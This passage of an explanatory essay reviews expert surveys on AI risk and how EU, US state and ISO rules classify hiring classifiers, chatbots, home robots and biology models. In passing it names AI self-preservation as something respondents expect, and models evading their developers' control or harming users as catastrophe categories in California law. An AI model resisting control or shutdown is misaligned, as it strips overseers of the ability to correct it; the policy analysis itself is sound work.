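The less worried respondents also knew fewer of the concepts that safety researchers use. Overall, 63% knew instrumental convergence by name at most, and 21% said they knew it fairly well or better. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew that concept, 15% agreed that people can always switch AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But that group was small, so 15% is only three or four people.

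Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than disagreement with them. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger far-fetched are likely to stop reading about it early, while those who find it plausible have a reason to read more and learn the vocabulary. Sceptics could also attribute some of the worry to unfamiliarity with practical machine learning, which the most worried respondents knew slightly less about.

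Some of Field's other results suggest that ignorance is a small part of the explanation. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. More people expected self-preservation (51%) than knew anything about instrumental convergence beyond its name (37%), so people can arrive at the idea without knowing the theory. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three that warned about dangerous technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, though a text that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test.

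The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk for a longer test, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records on other subjects, gave 0.12%. After long discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other. Both expected very capable AI before 2100, so their disagreement was not mainly about whether it would exist. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

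These sceptics stayed sceptical after hearing the arguments in detail, so unfamiliarity can't explain their view. But there were few of them, and most did not work in AI, so Field may still be right about some of the machine-learning researchers he surveyed. The institute's two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm, including extinction, within a thousand years.

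### Which scenarios worry researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest results came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the share of researchers who thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

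| Scenario | Share with substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools such as engineered viruses | About 70% |
| A very powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| An AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

The top-ranked scenarios don't require an AI with a body or aims of its own. A narrow program that only swaps faces in videos can make a deepfake. Loss of control ranks lower, but the same researchers gave an average 18.3% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Someone who puts that chance at 10% can still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

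The way a survey asks about danger affects how much danger people report. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. AI Impacts instead gave people a list of scenarios to rate. About 10% of the nearly 20,000 researchers it invited replied, leaving 1,580 after it removed people invited by mistake. Staff at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers.

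Wording also changes forecasts of when AI will match people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeats an earlier round's definition of high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers' answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts is not sure why they differ by 56 years. Perhaps people think of software when asked about tasks and of physical work such as plumbing when asked about occupations, but the survey did not test this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes that experts have no track record on this question, which makes their calibration hard to check.

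Other surveys in 2026 focused on outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. It recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, and 79% completed all three rounds. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes what appears to be the same study and reports that experts saw a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds safeguards. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, since Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded it.

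In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about large disasters directly caused by AI, cybercrime losses, and authoritarian backsliding in the ten largest economies (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Respondents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* named job losses, democratic backsliding, and AI companies' power over their regulators among their top concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, supported that survey.

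None of these surveys was designed to compare narrow systems with general ones, or software with robots. Field's definition of AGI directed people towards highly capable systems, and the outcome questions don't specify what kind of machine does the damage. Two of Field's respondents raised these distinctions in written comments. One doubted that neural networks would ever produce AGI but thought it quite possible to use AI tools where they are unsuitable, such as "a neural model directly controlling a vehicle". Another thought the main misconception was that catastrophe must come from rogue AI, when slow harms to society could accumulate instead, much as Kasirzadeh argues. Researchers could learn more by asking people what each of four or five specific machines could do at worst.

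### Official definitions

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in November 2023, concerns "frontier" AI. The term mostly refers to highly capable general-purpose models, but it also covers "specific narrow AI" whose harmful abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The signatories were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration doesn't name any narrow system that meets this description, and it imposes no duties.

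The International AI Safety Report has a tighter scope. Its 2025 and 2026 editions both cover general-purpose AI, while acknowledging that narrow AI is also relevant to safety. The 2025 edition attributes this choice to the rapid progress of general-purpose systems and the lack of research on their risks. Those are reasons to study general-purpose AI first, and they don't show that narrow AI is safe. The 2026 edition also draws the boundary loosely enough to include AlphaFold 3.

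These documents say less about whether a system has a body than about how wide a range of tasks it can do. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 agreement among researchers on priorities for AI safety research, lists robotic actions with text, images and sound as kinds of data that general-purpose models can handle. It also includes agents that operate computers. Its scope therefore covers a general model whether it runs a home robot or answers in a chat window, but not a welding arm in a cage.

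### The European Union's two tests

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties using two separate tests, one based on what a system is used for and the other on what the underlying model can do in general.

Under the first test, a system is "high-risk" if its intended use is on a list that includes employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a certain type of product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that type of product requires an outside assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A system doesn't have to be general or use modern machine learning, so a fairly simple scoring program can qualify.

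The second test applies to models. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for language models is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are pieces of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over, although it would hardly be more dangerous. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

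In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, so the delay does not reflect a new view of how dangerous the systems are. The delay does not affect the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

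| Date | Duties that begin |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that a chatbot is a machine |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically qualify if its failure creates no such danger, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. A program that schedules a lift's maintenance to save money might no longer count, but one that stops the doors from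 crushing someone still would.

Whether a system is an agent matters little in either test. The amendment lists "Agentic AI" separately from generative AI only in a set of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. Turning a chatbot into an agent does not make it high-risk unless the agent's job is on the list of uses.

### Rules for machines that move

The amendment also changed how the EU will regulate AI in robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers factory machines and much else, and it begins to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the rule: an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A system that keeps learning after sale clearly fits that description,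 but it is less clear whether a neural network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze does.

Machinery would originally have come under the AI Act's full high-risk rules as well, but the European Union has moved it to a group of products whose AI requirements are set in each product's own law. The Commission must write these requirements to apply by 2 August 2028 and to protect people as well as the AI Act would. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation for manufacturers, EUROGIP expects that companies will in principle no longer have to assess the AI component under one law and the whole machine under another. However, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the new AI requirements for about eighteen months after January 2027, unless the Commission introduces them early.

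Technical standards supply the detail that such laws leave out. Companies can usually choose whether to follow them, but following a standard that the EU has recognised is the easiest way to show compliance. Existing standards don't fully cover humanoid robots, according to a justification for a new one that BSI, the British standards body, reproduces. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance actively, the ones for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving about, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Balance matters for safety because a two-legged robot can fall on someone if its power is cut, whereas cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safer.

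ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that balance in this way, whether they move on legs or wheels. A committee was still reviewing the draft in June 2026. It covers only industrial environments, and the German standards body DIN lists further exclusions, including work underground and the handling of dangerous loads such as molten metal. A home humanoid would come under the standard for service robots, ISO 13482. The final draft of that standard's new edition, which was in the approval phase in June, includes requirements for physical contact between robots and people. These can help with collisions, but not with failures of judgement such as Alt and colleagues' example of a robot that gently hands over something dangerous. ISO is also drafting a standard for the data used to train humanoids, which is closer to the source of such mistakes.

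### American state laws on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses a test similar to the EU's second one but sets the threshold ten times higher. It covers developers of general models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. All of them must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

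The California law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The law therefore covers loss of control even when the model has no physical body, but it applies only to very large general models. The Robodebt scheme would not qualify, whatever it cost, because it did not use such a model. A series of suicides after separate conversations with a chatbot would not qualify either, because each would be a separate incident.

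### Four systems under these rules

| System | EU test by use | EU test by model | State frontier laws | Machinery law and robot standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring classifier | High-risk | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Chatbot on a leading model | Disclosure that it is a machine | Duties for the model's developer | Duties for the model's developer | Outside |
| Home robot run by a leading model | Depends on which product law applies | Duties for the model's developer | Duties for the model's developer | Depends on whether it is a household appliance |
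| Specialised biology model | Usually outside | Usually outside | Outside | Outside |

The hiring classifier is the least capable of the four but comes under the most detailed rules, because a bad score can keep someone from getting a job. However, the European Union exempts systems already on the market when its high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells a hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

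The strictest rules for a general chatbot apply to the model behind it. The model's developer has to consider catastrophic misuse and loss of control, while the company that offers the chatbot has to tell users they are talking to a machine. That disclosure would have made little difference to Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Some chatbots face other rules. California, for example, separately requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

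Home robots are harder to classify. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the European Union's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly a household appliance, but it is unclear whether a humanoid that cooks, carries shopping and helps someone out of a chair is one. If the humanoid is not an appliance, it is machinery, and the coming AI requirements will apply. If it is an appliance, the AI Act's product test applies through the radio rules instead, which often let manufacturers who follow recognised standards assess their own products. The robot could then avoid the high-risk category even though a mistake by its planner could injure someone. General product-safety law would still apply, but it was not written with planners in mind.

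The biology model is the clearest example of a system these rules don't cover. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include protein design, and the AI Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text, which a genome model can't. Evo 2, one of the models used to design the working bacteriophages, also falls below the computing thresholds. It has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the same approximation, its training took 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's. If a general agent operates the tool, the agent's developer may have duties, but the tool's developer has none under these tests.

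President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10²³ calculations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Training Evo 2 took about 22 times the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out, and neither the EU nor California has adopted a similar threshold.
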